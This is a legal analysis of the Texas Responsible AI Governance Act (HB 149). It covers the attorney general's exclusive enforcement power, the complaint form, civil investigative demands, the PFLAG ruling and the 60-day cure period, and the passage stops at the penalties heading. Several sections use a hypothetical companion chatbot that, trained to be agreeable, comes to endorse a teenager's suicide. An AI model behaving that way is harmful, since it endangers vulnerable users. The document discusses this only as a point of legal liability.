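# The Texas Attorney General's enforcement powers under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act

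## What the Act prohibits and who may enforce it

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, or the Act) bans a short list of uses of artificial intelligence and puts the attorney general in charge of enforcing the bans. The Legislature passed it in 2025 as House Bill 149, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its prohibitions and enforcement rules are in chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code. The Act covers almost any company whose AI product Texans use, but most of its bans apply only to someone who meant to do the harm, and injured people cannot sue under it.

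### From HB 1709 to HB 149

The Act began in December 2024 as a much larger bill, according to *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025). State representative Giovanni Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) would have regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh more than any other factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, housing or medical care. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete an impact assessment every year. HB 149, the bill that became the Act, dropped the high-risk category and the assessments, though its penalty section still refers to reasonable care. The House passed HB 149 by 146–3 on April 23, 2025, the Senate passed an amended version 31–0 on May 23, and the House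 accepted the amendments 121–17 on May 30, according to the certificates at the end of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22.

Some of the Act's odder limits come from the Senate's amendments. The House version, which the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) summarizes, had no special rule for banks and no definition of "governmental entity". The Senate added both, and its definition leaves out public universities and hospital districts. The Senate also narrowed a ban on chatbots that pose as children in sexual conversations, so that it covers only systems that engage in such conversations rather than any system "capable of" them.

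### Whom the Act reaches

An "artificial intelligence system" is any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. This definition covers chatbots, credit-scoring models and spam filters. HB 1709 listed tools it would ordinarily exempt, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters. HB 149 has no such list, so whether it covers a tool depends largely on whether the tool "infers". A formula that a person typed into a spreadsheet probably doesn't.

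A developer makes an AI system that someone provides in Texas, whether by sale, lease or gift. A deployer puts such a system into use there. Ferraro and Saber point out that ordinary Texas companies are therefore deployers if they use AI tools or pass them on to customers. The Act applies to anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. HB 1709 would have exempted small businesses, but HB 149 has no size threshold.

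A consumer is a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, not as an employee or in business. The term determines who must receive certain AI disclosures and who may use the attorney general's complaint form, but the main prohibitions protect any "person" or "individual". For example, if a screening program is used to intentionally reject a job applicant because of race, the ban on discrimination applies even though the applicant is not a consumer.

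### The duties and prohibitions

The table follows the codified chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

| Section | Who must comply | What it requires or forbids | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.051(b) | Governmental agencies | Must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system | None |
| 552.051(f) | Health-care providers | Must tell patients about AI used in their care, normally by the first day of service | None |
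| 552.052 | Any person | No AI meant to push someone toward self-harm, harming others or crime | "intentionally aims" |
| 552.053 | Governmental entities | No social scoring that may lead to unjustified or out-of-context ill-treatment, or to a breach of rights | Intent to assign a score |
| 552.054(b) | Governmental entities | No identifying individuals from biometric data or scraped images without consent, where the gathering infringes a legal right | Purpose of identifying someone |
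| 552.054(c) | Anyone subject to the state biometric law | Any breach of that law also breaches the Act | None |
| 552.055 | Any person | No AI built or used to impair federal constitutional rights | "sole intent" |
| 552.056 | Any person, with exceptions for insurers and banks | No AI for discrimination that existing law already forbids | "intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| 552.057(1) | Any person | No AI for making or distributing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "sole intent" |
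| 552.057(2) | Any person | No chatbots that hold sexual conversations while posing as a child | "intentionally" |

"Sole intent" is the hardest of these standards to prove. A company that sells a general image generator to designers has a lawful purpose, so it stays outside section 552.057(1) even if it knows that some customers make illegal pictures. The provision most clearly covers an app whose only function is to produce unlawful sexual deepfakes of real people. But the app's maker could add an innocent feature, such as a tool for trying on clothes, and argue that its intent was no longer "sole". A court could treat the added feature as a pretext, but the attorney general would have to prove that it was one.

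The same words appear in section 552.055, which bans impairing constitutional rights. That ban is also hard to apply to private companies, because most federal constitutional rights restrain governments. A private platform that deletes a user's posts, for example, does not ordinarily violate the First Amendment, and section 552.055(b) bars reading the Act to expand any constitutional right. Section 552.055 therefore applies mainly to public bodies and the vendors who build for them.

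Section 552.052, on self-harm, violence and crime, uses the looser phrase "intentionally aims". Suppose a companion chatbot, over several weeks, comes to agree with a teenager that suicide is reasonable. Its developer trained it to be agreeable and to keep people talking, and never set out to encourage suicide. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the developer has not violated the section. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, in Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), read the prohibitions generally this way, as covering deliberate uses and design choices but not harm that merely resulted from a generally designed tool. The attorney general's best reply would be that a company which learns of the pattern and leaves the product unchanged has also made a choice. But that choice shows only that the company knew what would happen, which is a good deal weaker than aiming at it.

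Section 552.057(2) is easier to violate than it looks. Ferraro and Saber treat chatbots that engage in sexual role-play while imitating children as part of the "sole intent" ban, but the legislature put them in a separate paragraph, where the only mental-state word is "intentionally", placed next to "develop or distribute". A developer would argue that it violates the paragraph only if it intended the sexual role-play. The attorney general could answer that it need only have intended to distribute a system that in fact behaves this way. I doubt a court would accept that argument for a general chatbot that one user had coaxed into the role-play, but the text doesn't rule it out.

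A discrimination violation under the Act requires intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a race, sex, age or religious group. A disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, is not enough "by itself". For example, a hiring program does not violate the Act merely because it rejects older applicants at twice the usual rate. Because the Act says "by itself", the attorney general can still use that rate alongside other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asks for younger staff.

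Three provisions can be violated without bad intent. The simplest requires government agencies to disclose their use of AI. It uses the term "governmental agency," while the Act elsewhere uses "governmental entity." Public universities are excluded from the term "governmental entity," but that exclusion may not apply to "governmental agency."

The health-care duty also has a drafting problem. Providers must give "the disclosure under Subsection (b)", but subsection (b) concerns only governmental agencies. A private clinic could therefore argue that the duty applies only to public providers. Ferraro and Saber read it as covering private providers too, which is the better reading because the text refers to "the provider" without qualification.

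The Act's broadest prohibition is section 552.054(c), which makes any violation of the Texas law on capture or use of biometric identifiers (CUBI, section 503.001 of the same code) a violation of the Act as well. CUBI generally requires a business to inform people and get their consent before it captures fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. The rest of section 552.054 concerns governments, but subsection (c) is not limited to them and does not mention AI. Read literally, it means that a gym that stores its members' fingerprints without consent violates the Act even if it uses no AI. HB 149 also relaxed CUBI by letting companies train AI systems on biometric identifiers without consent, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

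### Exclusive authority and the bar on private suits

Section 552.101(a) gives the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the chapter, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies. District, county and city attorneys therefore cannot bring a case under it. The earlier bill, HB 1709, gave the attorney general authority without the word "exclusive" and did not bar private suits.

Section 552.101(b) of HB 149 addresses the private right of action, which is an injured person's right to sue under a statute without waiting for the government. It says the chapter "does not provide a basis for" such a right and "is not subject to" one for a violation "of this chapter or any other law". An injured person therefore cannot sue for a breach of the Act, but the phrase "or any other law" is difficult to interpret.

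The family of the teenager with the companion chatbot might sue the developer for negligence and defective design, both claims under ordinary Texas tort law, the judge-made law of civil wrongs. On a narrow reading of section 552.101(b), the suit goes ahead, but the family cannot argue that a breach of section 552.052 proves negligence, or plead that breach through another statute that lets individuals sue. The developer is immune on a broad reading. It would argue that tort law is "any other law" and that the legislature has barred private suits over AI harms of this kind.

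The developer has a respectable argument against the narrow reading. Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the narrow reading seems to need only "does not provide a basis for," which would make "is not subject to" redundant. The Act's design also supports the developer. The legislature required proof of intent and gave companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general may sue, and a negligence suit avoids both requirements.

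Still, the narrow reading is clearly stronger. The subject of the sentence is "this chapter", not "a developer" or "conduct that this chapter covers", and when the legislature wanted to shield defendants it wrote, in section 552.105(e), that a defendant "may not be found liable". The leftover phrase still has an effect under the narrow reading, because it stops a plaintiff from using the right to sue in another statute to enforce the Act. If "any other law" did remove private claims, there would be no natural limit on which ones. Texas courts are reluctant to find that a statute has abolished a common-law claim unless the legislature made that clear, and the state constitution's guarantee of open courts gives them another reason for caution. The legislative history does not help the developer either. The sentence was already in its present form when the bill left the House, and the Senate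 Research Center restated it without explanation.

Even the broad reading would not bar federal claims, because a state legislature cannot take away a right to sue that Congress created. For example, a worker who suffers discrimination by an AI hiring tool keeps any claim under federal employment law.

### Licensing agencies

Section 552.106 is the only exception to the attorney general's exclusive authority to enforce the Act. It lets a state agency sanction a person who holds its license, registration or certificate, but only after the person has been found in violation of the Act and the attorney general has recommended further action. The agency may then suspend or revoke the license, put the holder on probation, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. Under this section, the state medical board could sanction a doctor who concealed the use of AI from patients, but no agency could sanction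 a software company that has no Texas license.

Both conditions give the attorney general control over whether an agency can impose sanctions. The finding must be made under section 552.105, which governs the attorney general's own lawsuits, so an agency cannot sanction a company that fixes the problem in time or settles without a finding. Under HB 1709, agencies could have imposed similar sanctions for prohibited uses without waiting for the attorney general.

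### Limits on the authority

Cities and counties cannot regulate AI use themselves, because Section 552.003 overrides any local ordinance, rule or other regulation "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". HB 1709 would have overridden only local rules on high-risk systems, so the legislature broadened the preemption of local rules even as it narrowed the state's own prohibitions. The wording may reach further than intended. For example, a school district is a political subdivision, and its rule on students' use of chatbots is, on its face, a rule regarding the use of AI systems.

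Insurers and banks have separate carve-outs, but only from the ban on discrimination, so both remain subject to the ban on encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. The discrimination ban does not apply to an insurer's insurance services if the insurer is subject to the existing statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices in insurance, and the same goes for developers whose systems insurers use. A federally insured bank counts as compliant with the discrimination ban if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws". Read literally, this means a bank that had broken an unrelated banking rule would lose the protection. Under section 552.002, the chapter does not authorize any agency except the Department of Insurance to regulate the business of insurance, and an insurer could raise that against the attorney general too.

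The same section forbids reading the chapter to impose a requirement that adversely affects a person's rights, including free speech. A chatbot company would probably cite this provision whenever the attorney general's complaint concerns what the chatbot wrote.

The Act also creates a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the Texas Department of Information Resources lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licenses. During the test, the attorney general may not pursue a participant for breaking a law that the program has waived. The program cannot waive the duties and prohibitions in the table above, so Ferraro and Saber call it "only a shallow safe harbor". As of May 2026, the department had not publicized a standard way to apply, according to Chambers.

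### The federal threat

A federal law could displace much of the Act. After Congress dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from its budget bill in the summer of 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Chambers, the order directed the Department of Justice to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify such laws, and it let agencies condition some grants, including rural broadband money, on a state's agreement not to enforce them. Commerce had not published its list as of early April 2026.

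An executive order does not repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the Act conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

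Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering state laws related to AI development. Most of the Act's prohibitions apply to anyone who may "develop or deploy" a system, so the bill might preempt the bans on development but leave the bans on deployment in force.

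By early December 2026 there was still no national AI standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers from January, could produce a national standard. The White House's March 20, 2026 framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers. That would protect Texas's ordinary consumer-protection law more clearly than the Act, which is specific to AI.

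### Who holds the office

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, so who holds the office matters more than it would for a law that private plaintiffs can also enforce. Ken Paxton, a Republican, has been attorney general for as long as the Act has been in effect. He ran for the US Senate in 2026 and lost to James Talarico. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton on November 3 and will succeed Paxton in January 2027. Johnson is the first Democrat to win the office since 1994, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General’s Office for Democrats* (2026). He was in the state Senate when it passed HB 149 without a dissenting vote.

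The attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue", according to the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus, quoted in *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026). Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson has said that he will enforce laws he dislikes, but not those he considers unconstitutional. In an interview in The Gilmer Mirror, *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), he lists consumer protection and antitrust among his most urgent priorities and says that Paxton neglected them. Paxton did, however, sue OpenAI in October 2026, as *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported.

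## Consumer complaints and civil investigative demands

An investigation under the Act starts with a complaint on the attorney general's website. The complaint allows the office to issue a civil investigative demand (CID), which is a written order before any lawsuit to hand over documents, answer questions or testify. The rules for these demands come from a 1983 antitrust statute and protect companies better than the Act's short text suggests.

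### The complaint form

Section 552.102 requires the attorney general to maintain an "online mechanism" through which consumers, meaning Texans acting in a personal or household capacity, can complain of violations. Section 8 of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* set a deadline of September 1, 2026, eight months after the bans took effect. Section 9 weakens that deadline by excusing a state agency from any duty under the Act in a fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for that duty, though the agency must then report the omission and its likely cost to the Legislative Budget Board. The attorney general has little reason to use this exception, because the office could not issue civil investigative demands under the Act without a complaint form.

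The Texas Attorney General's office seems to have met the Act's requirement with its existing privacy complaint form. In June 2026 the office's complaint page directed complaints about AI systems to that form, and web searches in early December found no separate page for AI. The Act doesn't require a separate page, so the privacy form is probably enough. The office began taking privacy complaints online in July 2024 and received over 2,000 in the first year, according to its own release. That figure predates the Act and covers data practices generally.

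To file a complaint online, the complainant gives the business's name and address, describes the problem and can attach up to ten files. The complaint page doesn't mention an oath. Complaints are open to the public, and the complainant may never hear back. The office also invites tips by email, but an emailed tip probably isn't a complaint "through the online mechanism" and so could not support a civil investigative demand.

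The complaint must allege "a violation of this chapter", which can be hard for an ordinary person to do. For example, a mother might write that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself, but section 552.052 also requires that the developer or deployer intentionally aimed at that result, and she has no way of knowing whether it did. If complainants had to allege intent, the form would be nearly useless, so a court would probably accept any complaint whose facts could amount to a violation.

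A different law, Senate Bill 1964 of 2025, requires the attorney general to set up another AI complaint page. Under section 2054.710 of the Government Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), any "person" can use that page to report an AI system that allegedly infringed their constitutional rights, damaged their livelihood or caused unlawful harm. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, receives every complaint, and the complainant can ask it for an explanation.

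SB 1964 mainly covers AI that state agencies and local governments buy or use, according to the Senate Research Center's analysis of the bill. The attorney general can sue to stop violations, and a state agency can eventually void a vendor's contract. SB 1964 required the complaint page only "as soon as practicable", but the attorney general's first summary of complaints was due to the legislature by November 30, 2026. A complaint submitted on that page does not support a civil investigative demand under HB 149 unless the attorney general's office uses one form for both laws.

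### What can trigger a demand

Under section 552.103(a), the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand "to determine if a violation has ..." after receiving a complaint through the online mechanism. The statute limits these complaints to consumers, who must be individuals acting outside an employment context. Infonaligy's *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1* (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, is therefore too broad when it says that any "employee, customer, or competitor" can file one. For example, a recruiter who discovers that her employer set up its hiring program to reject older applicants is not a consumer, because she is acting in an employment context. A competing company is not a consumer either, because it is not an individual.

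The attorney general could still argue that her complaint counts. Section 552.102 makes the form available to "a consumer", but section 552.103(a) refers only to a complaint received through the mechanism, without specifying who sent it. Under section 551.003, courts must construe the Act broadly. And if only consumers' complaints counted, the rejected applicants could not trigger a CID either, although the ban on discrimination protects them. The employer would answer that this reading makes the word "consumer" pointless, and the employer has the better argument on the text. That argument may not help the employer much in practice, because a customer or a concerned neighbor could report the same facts.

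The complaint requirement matters more when the office wants to investigate on its own initiative. If a newspaper reports that an app makes sexual deepfakes of real people, the attorney general cannot issue a CID under the Act based on the article alone. The office would have to wait for a complaint, though one might arrive within a day if the article is widely read. The text does not stop one of the office's own lawyers from filing a complaint as a private individual, but a company that found out would have good evidence of bad faith.

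The office can also open an investigation under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer-protection law, which requires no complaint. Section 17.61 lets the office demand documents whenever its consumer protection division "believes" that someone may have material relevant to a possible violation, according to Justia's *Section 17.61. Civil Investigative Demand* (2025). The office's October 2026 suit against OpenAI rests on consumer-protection laws, according to Kite's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026).

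The Attorney General's office can use documents from a demand under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) only to enforce the DTPA, unless a court orders otherwise or the company consents, so it could not simply attach them to a complaint under the Responsible AI Governance Act. The antitrust rules that govern civil investigative demands under the AI act let the office use what it collects in any court case to which the state is a party, including a DTPA suit.

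It is less clear whether the attorney general can send a CID to a developer whom the complaint does not name. Ferraro and Saber imagine a Texas company that offers a language model built by an out-of-state firm. One Texan complains that the model censors speech in violation of the First Amendment. They conclude that the attorney general could send CIDs to both companies.

The attorney general can clearly demand information from the developer if the complaint names both it and the Texas company, but this power is doubtful if the complaint names only the Texas company. Section 552.103(b) lets the attorney general request information "from the person reported through the online mechanism", and in that case nobody reported the developer. The attorney general would reply that section 552.103(a) contains no such limit, and that the antitrust statute allows demands to anyone who may have relevant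 information. The developer has the stronger argument because courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one, though a second complaint naming the developer might defeat its objection.

### What the office may request

Section 552.103(b) allows the attorney general to request:

1. a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits;
2. a description of the type of data used to program or train it;
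3. a high-level description of the categories of data it processes as inputs;
4. a high-level description of its outputs;
5. any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance;
6. any known limitations;
7. a high-level description of monitoring and user safeguards after deployment, including a deployer's process for handling problems;
8. any other relevant documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation.

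Only four of the eight items the attorney general can demand are limited to "high-level" descriptions. A company could provide most of the first seven from the technical summary it already gives customers, although disclosing its AI system's known limitations might be embarrassing.

The last item is much more open-ended. Suppose the office is investigating the companion chatbot that came to agree with a teenager about suicide. It would want the conversation logs and the developer's internal emails about why the model was trained to be so agreeable. The developer could argue that a catch-all at the end of a list covers only things like the items before it, and that the seven earlier items, which concern summaries and metrics, are nothing like emails. This is a standard argument about lists in statutes, but it is weak here because most of the Act's bans depend on intent, and a high-level description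 of a chatbot's outputs is almost no evidence of what its developer intended. If the last item did not cover internal documents, the attorney general could rarely use a CID for its stated purpose of finding out whether a violation has occurred.

The words "relevant" and "reasonably necessary" set some limit on what the attorney general can demand. For example, a complaint about one chatbot would not justify a demand for the source code of every product the company sells.

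### The borrowed antitrust procedure

The Act has almost no procedure of its own for civil investigative demands. Section 552.103(a) requires the attorney general to issue them under the procedures in Section 15.10 of the state antitrust law, *Monopolies, Trusts and Conspiracies in Restraint of Trade*.

A CID under section 15.10 must describe the activities under investigation, list each statute and section that the company may have violated, and tell the company that it has a right to object. A demand for documents must identify them with "reasonable specificity" and allow a reasonable time to produce them. Written questions must be definite. A witness who testifies may bring a lawyer and correct the transcript. Any CID can seek only what a party could obtain through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a civil lawsuit, so communications between a company and its lawyers stay privileged.

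A company that objects to a civil investigative demand (CID) may petition a district court in its home county or in Travis County to modify or cancel it. The company must file within 20 days of receiving the CID or before the compliance date, whichever comes first.

Filing the petition suspends the deadline for the parts of the CID that the company challenges, but the company must comply with the rest. The court presumes that the attorney general acted in good faith and within the office's authority unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a dispute about whether a complainant was really a consumer, the company would therefore have to produce that evidence. The public status of complaints may help it do so.

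If a company neither complies with a civil investigative demand (CID) nor petitions against it, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, and disobeying the court's final order is contempt. Anyone who hides, destroys or falsifies documents to evade a CID commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. The fine is small for a large AI company, but the threat of jail might deter individual employees from destroying documents.

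The complaint is public, but the company's answers are generally confidential. The attorney general may use them in the state's investigations and court cases, and may share them with other state or federal officials who enforce the law. If the company has marked material as a trade secret or confidential, the office must give the company 15 days' notice before disclosing it, and the company can ask a court for a protective order. The office does not have to give this notice for unmarked material, such as a developer's unmarked description of its training data.

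The attorney general may not demand documents from a proprietorship or partnership with an annual gross income of $5 million or less. Incorporated businesses, even one-person startups, do not qualify for this exemption. The exemption covers only documents, so the office could still send an exempt partnership written questions or call a partner to testify.

The attorney general might argue that this exemption is not a "procedure" and so does not carry over to the Act. However, the exemption is in the same sentence of section 15.10(b) that allows antitrust demands to "any person" with relevant information. The office would find it hard to justify relying on that phrase to send a demand to a developer nobody had reported while ignoring the exemption.

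Section 15.10 has not changed since 2023. Its official history lists only its enactment in 1983, and the current wording matches Justia's *Section 15.10. Civil Investigative Demands* (2023). According to the Senate Research Center's analysis, a 2021 bill, SB 1247, would have strengthened confidentiality for CID materials and made notice of the right to object clearer, but the section shows no amendment from that year.

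The Act borrows its procedure for civil investigative demands from an antitrust statute, which defines an "investigation" as an inquiry into antitrust violations. The procedure can work under the Act only if a court reads that definition to cover violations of the Act. A court may be less willing to adapt the statute's other provisions. For example, a company can ask for its documents back at the end of "an antitrust investigation", and the attorney general could argue that an AI investigation is not one.

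Officials who receive civil investigative demand material from the attorney general may not use it for criminal enforcement. This restriction is awkward where the Act overlaps with criminal law. For example, section 552.057 defines its ban by reference to the Penal Code, but the attorney general could not give a deepfake app's internal documents, obtained through a demand, to a district attorney for a prosecution.

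The founder of such an app might also refuse to testify for fear of self-incrimination. In an antitrust case, section 15.13 lets a court grant immunity from prosecution and compel the testimony. The Act does not mention section 15.13, but that section applies to anyone properly served with a demand "pursuant to Section 15.10", so the attorney general could argue that it covers the founder too.

### Is one complaint too little?

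Ferraro and Saber object that a single complaint, which "need not be sworn or verified", lets the attorney general investigate without reasonable suspicion or probable cause. They expect the Act to expose many companies to investigation and few to punishment.

They are right that the Act sets a low bar. The state's data privacy law, which also borrows the procedures of section 15.10, allows a CID only if the attorney general has "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has violated it, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.153*. The legislature did not include that phrase in HB 149. The First Amendment complaint in their example would almost certainly fail as a case, since section 552.055 hardly applies to private companies, but it could still produce a CID.

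Section 15.10 partly addresses the objection by requiring the CID to name the provision the company may have violated, which gives a judge something to measure the requests against. The companies Ferraro and Saber discuss could petition to narrow the CID, and they would not have to produce the disputed documents in the meantime. If a court treats section 15.10(b) as part of the borrowed procedure, the attorney general would also need "reason to believe" that the recipient has relevant information. That standard concerns who holds the evidence, so the attorney general would not need to suspect that the company broke the law.

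The remaining problem is the cost of contesting a demand. A large developer can hire lawyers and file a petition within 20 days, but a Texas retailer with a chatbot on its website might find it cheaper to hand over everything, even in response to a foolish complaint. The retailer already faced this risk under the DTPA, which lets the office demand documents without any complaint. The Act mainly adds a new set of possible violations for the office to ask about.

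### The PFLAG decision

Texas courts have recently made it harder to resist a CID. On March 13, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas sided largely with the attorney general in *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc.* (No. 24-0892), a dispute over a DTPA demand that did not involve AI.

PFLAG, a nonprofit that supports LGBTQ+ people and their families, had joined a lawsuit against the state's ban on transgender medical treatment for minors. Its director, Brian Bond, said in an affidavit that families were asking its chapters for "alternative avenues to maintain care in Texas". The attorney general suspected that some doctors were continuing the banned treatments and disguising them in bills to insurers, which could violate the DTPA. In February 2024 the office demanded documents behind the affidavit, although it did not suspect PFLAG itself of breaking the law.

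PFLAG petitioned to set the demand aside. The office then narrowed it and agreed that PFLAG could redact its members' identities, but after a trial, the court ruled only on the original version. It accepted PFLAG's explanation that the affidavit referred to lawful care, set aside most of the demand and barred the office from asking for more.

The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Blacklock wrote that the DTPA requires only a belief that the recipient may have relevant material, and that a court should ask whether the belief has a reasonable basis, not whether it is true. Bond's words could reasonably refer to unlawful treatment, so the office was entitled to seek material from PFLAG. The trial court should also have considered the narrowed demand. The Supreme Court ordered PFLAG to answer five of the seven requests, with some limits and subject to privilege. It did not enforce the requests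 for PFLAG's bylaws and its agreements with local chapters, because the office had not explained why they were relevant.

The court also wanted these disputes resolved quickly; this one had lasted more than two years. It said judges should handle them like ordinary discovery disputes, usually without an evidentiary hearing and never with a full trial.

The ruling interprets section 17.61 of the DTPA, so it does not bind courts on section 15.10, but much of its reasoning should apply there too. Both statutes limit demands to what a party could get through discovery. Section 15.10 is, if anything, more favorable to the attorney general, because it contains an express presumption of good faith. A chatbot company that assures a judge that its internal emails show no wrongdoing will probably fare no better than PFLAG did.

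Under the DTPA, the attorney general's own belief starts the process, and the court saw no value in asking whether an investigation already existed. The Act instead requires a complaint submitted through the online mechanism. A judge can check whether one arrived without second-guessing the attorney general, and *PFLAG* gives no reason to excuse its absence.

The privacy reasoning also applies less well here. The redactions and the DTPA's strict confidentiality rule reassured the court. That rule keeps documents inside the attorney general's office unless DTPA enforcement requires otherwise, whereas Section 15.10 lets the office share material with other state and federal officials. A companion-chatbot company that receives a demand for thousands of users' intimate conversations could therefore make a stronger case for protection than PFLAG. The court left room for such a case when it told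 judges to take the privacy of intimate communications seriously even where no formal privilege applies. It also accepted that an aggressive CID might amount to an unconstitutional search. The attorney general's easiest reply would be to let the company remove the users' names, an approach that worked against PFLAG.

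## The 60-day cure period and the civil penalties

Before suing under the Act, the attorney general must send the company a written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the violation in that time pays nothing. Otherwise, the penalty could be $10,000 or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending largely on the meaning of "violation" and "uncurable", which the Act doesn't define.

### From notice to lawsuit

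Under section 552.104 of the Texas Legislature's codified text, the process starts when the attorney general "determines" that someone has violated or is violating the Act. The section sets no standard of proof and doesn't require a civil investigative demand first. Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* that the office can also act on violations it discovers while investigating under other state laws.

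The notice must identify the specific provisions at issue, but it need not describe the facts. It could cite the ban on discrimination without saying which hiring tool the office has in mind.

After giving notice, the attorney general may not bring "an action" before the 60th day, a term that covers suits for injunctions (court orders to stop) as well as penalties. The company must finish its cure before the 60th day, so it has 59 days. If the office gives notice on March 1, the company has until April 29, and the office may sue on April 30. If Paxton sends a notice in mid-December 2026, the office could not sue until mid-February 2027, when Johnson will be attorney general.

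To block the suit, the company must cure the violation and give the attorney general a written statement that it has cured the "alleged" violation, supplied documents showing how, and made any necessary policy changes to reasonably prevent further violations. The word "alleged" lets a company sign without admitting anything. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that the policy changes must guard against further violations generally, not just a repeat of the one cured.

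According to the Senate Research Center, the House version also required the company to notify the state's AI council and, if technically feasible, the consumer who complained. The final Act does not require either notice.

The right to cure has no expiry date, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The Act also does not limit it to a first offense. A company that violates the Act again a year later gets another notice and another 60 days, unless the attorney general can show that the company never actually cured the original violation.

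### What counts as a cure

The Act doesn't define "cure", and some violations are much easier to fix than others. If a clinic uses AI to read scans and forgets to tell 400 patients by the deadline, the first day of service, it can no longer comply on time. It can still write to the patients and add a disclosure to its intake form. A strict court might call every missed deadline uncurable, but then the heaviest penalties would apply to a breach that providers can easily commit by accident. Late notice is probably enough, although a patient who would have refused the AI reading has lost that choice.

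The discriminatory hiring program is harder to cure. Suppose the employer switches it off the day after the notice arrives. The employer would argue that the Act forbids deploying a system with intent to discriminate, and that it no longer deploys one. The attorney general would answer that curing a violation requires more than stopping it. The employer could reconsider the rejected applicants by a fair process, but it has already filled some of the jobs, and a court would have to decide whether a partial remedy counts as a cure.

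The chatbot example is limited to a developer that instructed its product to encourage self-harm, because a general companion chatbot probably doesn't violate section 552.052. Once a user has acted on the encouragement, no software change can undo the injury, so this is about the clearest example of a violation that can't be cured. If the office finds the instructions before anyone is hurt, deleting them might be a complete cure.

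Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) anticipates that companies will argue that every violation is curable because anyone with enough time and money can change software. The firm argues that courts are unlikely to accept this because it would leave the word "uncurable" with no effect. It finds the line between curable and uncurable violations unclear, since the legislature may have had in mind the severity of the violation, the time needed to fix it, or something else.

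The Act's history suggests that a violation isn't uncurable merely because it is serious. Capriglione's earlier bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, applied the $80,000-to-$200,000 penalty to any uncured "prohibited use" and, separately, to uncurable violations. HB 149 kept that penalty only for uncurable violations. The better test is whether the company can still put right what the violation did to people. That test fits the ordinary meaning of "cure", though it is hard to apply to bans that a company can violate before harming anyone.

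Norton Rose Fulbright warns that even when a company can fix a violation, 60 days may be too short to modify a complex system, particularly if the company didn't build it. The notice would then work like a cease-and-desist order, because the company could comply in time only by switching the system off. The Act has no procedure for extensions, but the attorney general doesn't have to sue on the 60th day and could give a cooperative company more time.

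The 60-day wait also applies to violations that nobody can cure. If the self-harm chatbot has already led to a death, the attorney general still can't ask a court for an injunction under the Act until the 60th day, and the developer may leave it running in the meantime. The office's quickest option would be to sue under a different law. A developer would have only a weak argument that section 552.104 blocks such a suit. The section bars "an action against the person" without saying under which law, but it concerns notices of violations of "this chapter", and nothing in it suggests that the legislature meant to suspend the rest of Texas law for 60 days.

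The Act also doesn't say who decides, before a lawsuit, whether a claimed cure is good enough. The attorney general doesn't have to approve or even answer the company's statement, so the company may not know before a lawsuit whether its cure is sufficient. But the bar on suing depends on whether the company "cures" the violation, not on whether the attorney general is satisfied, so a company that is sued anyway can ask the judge to dismiss the case.

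### The three penalties

Section 552.105(a) sets these amounts, payable to the state rather than to anyone the violation harmed:

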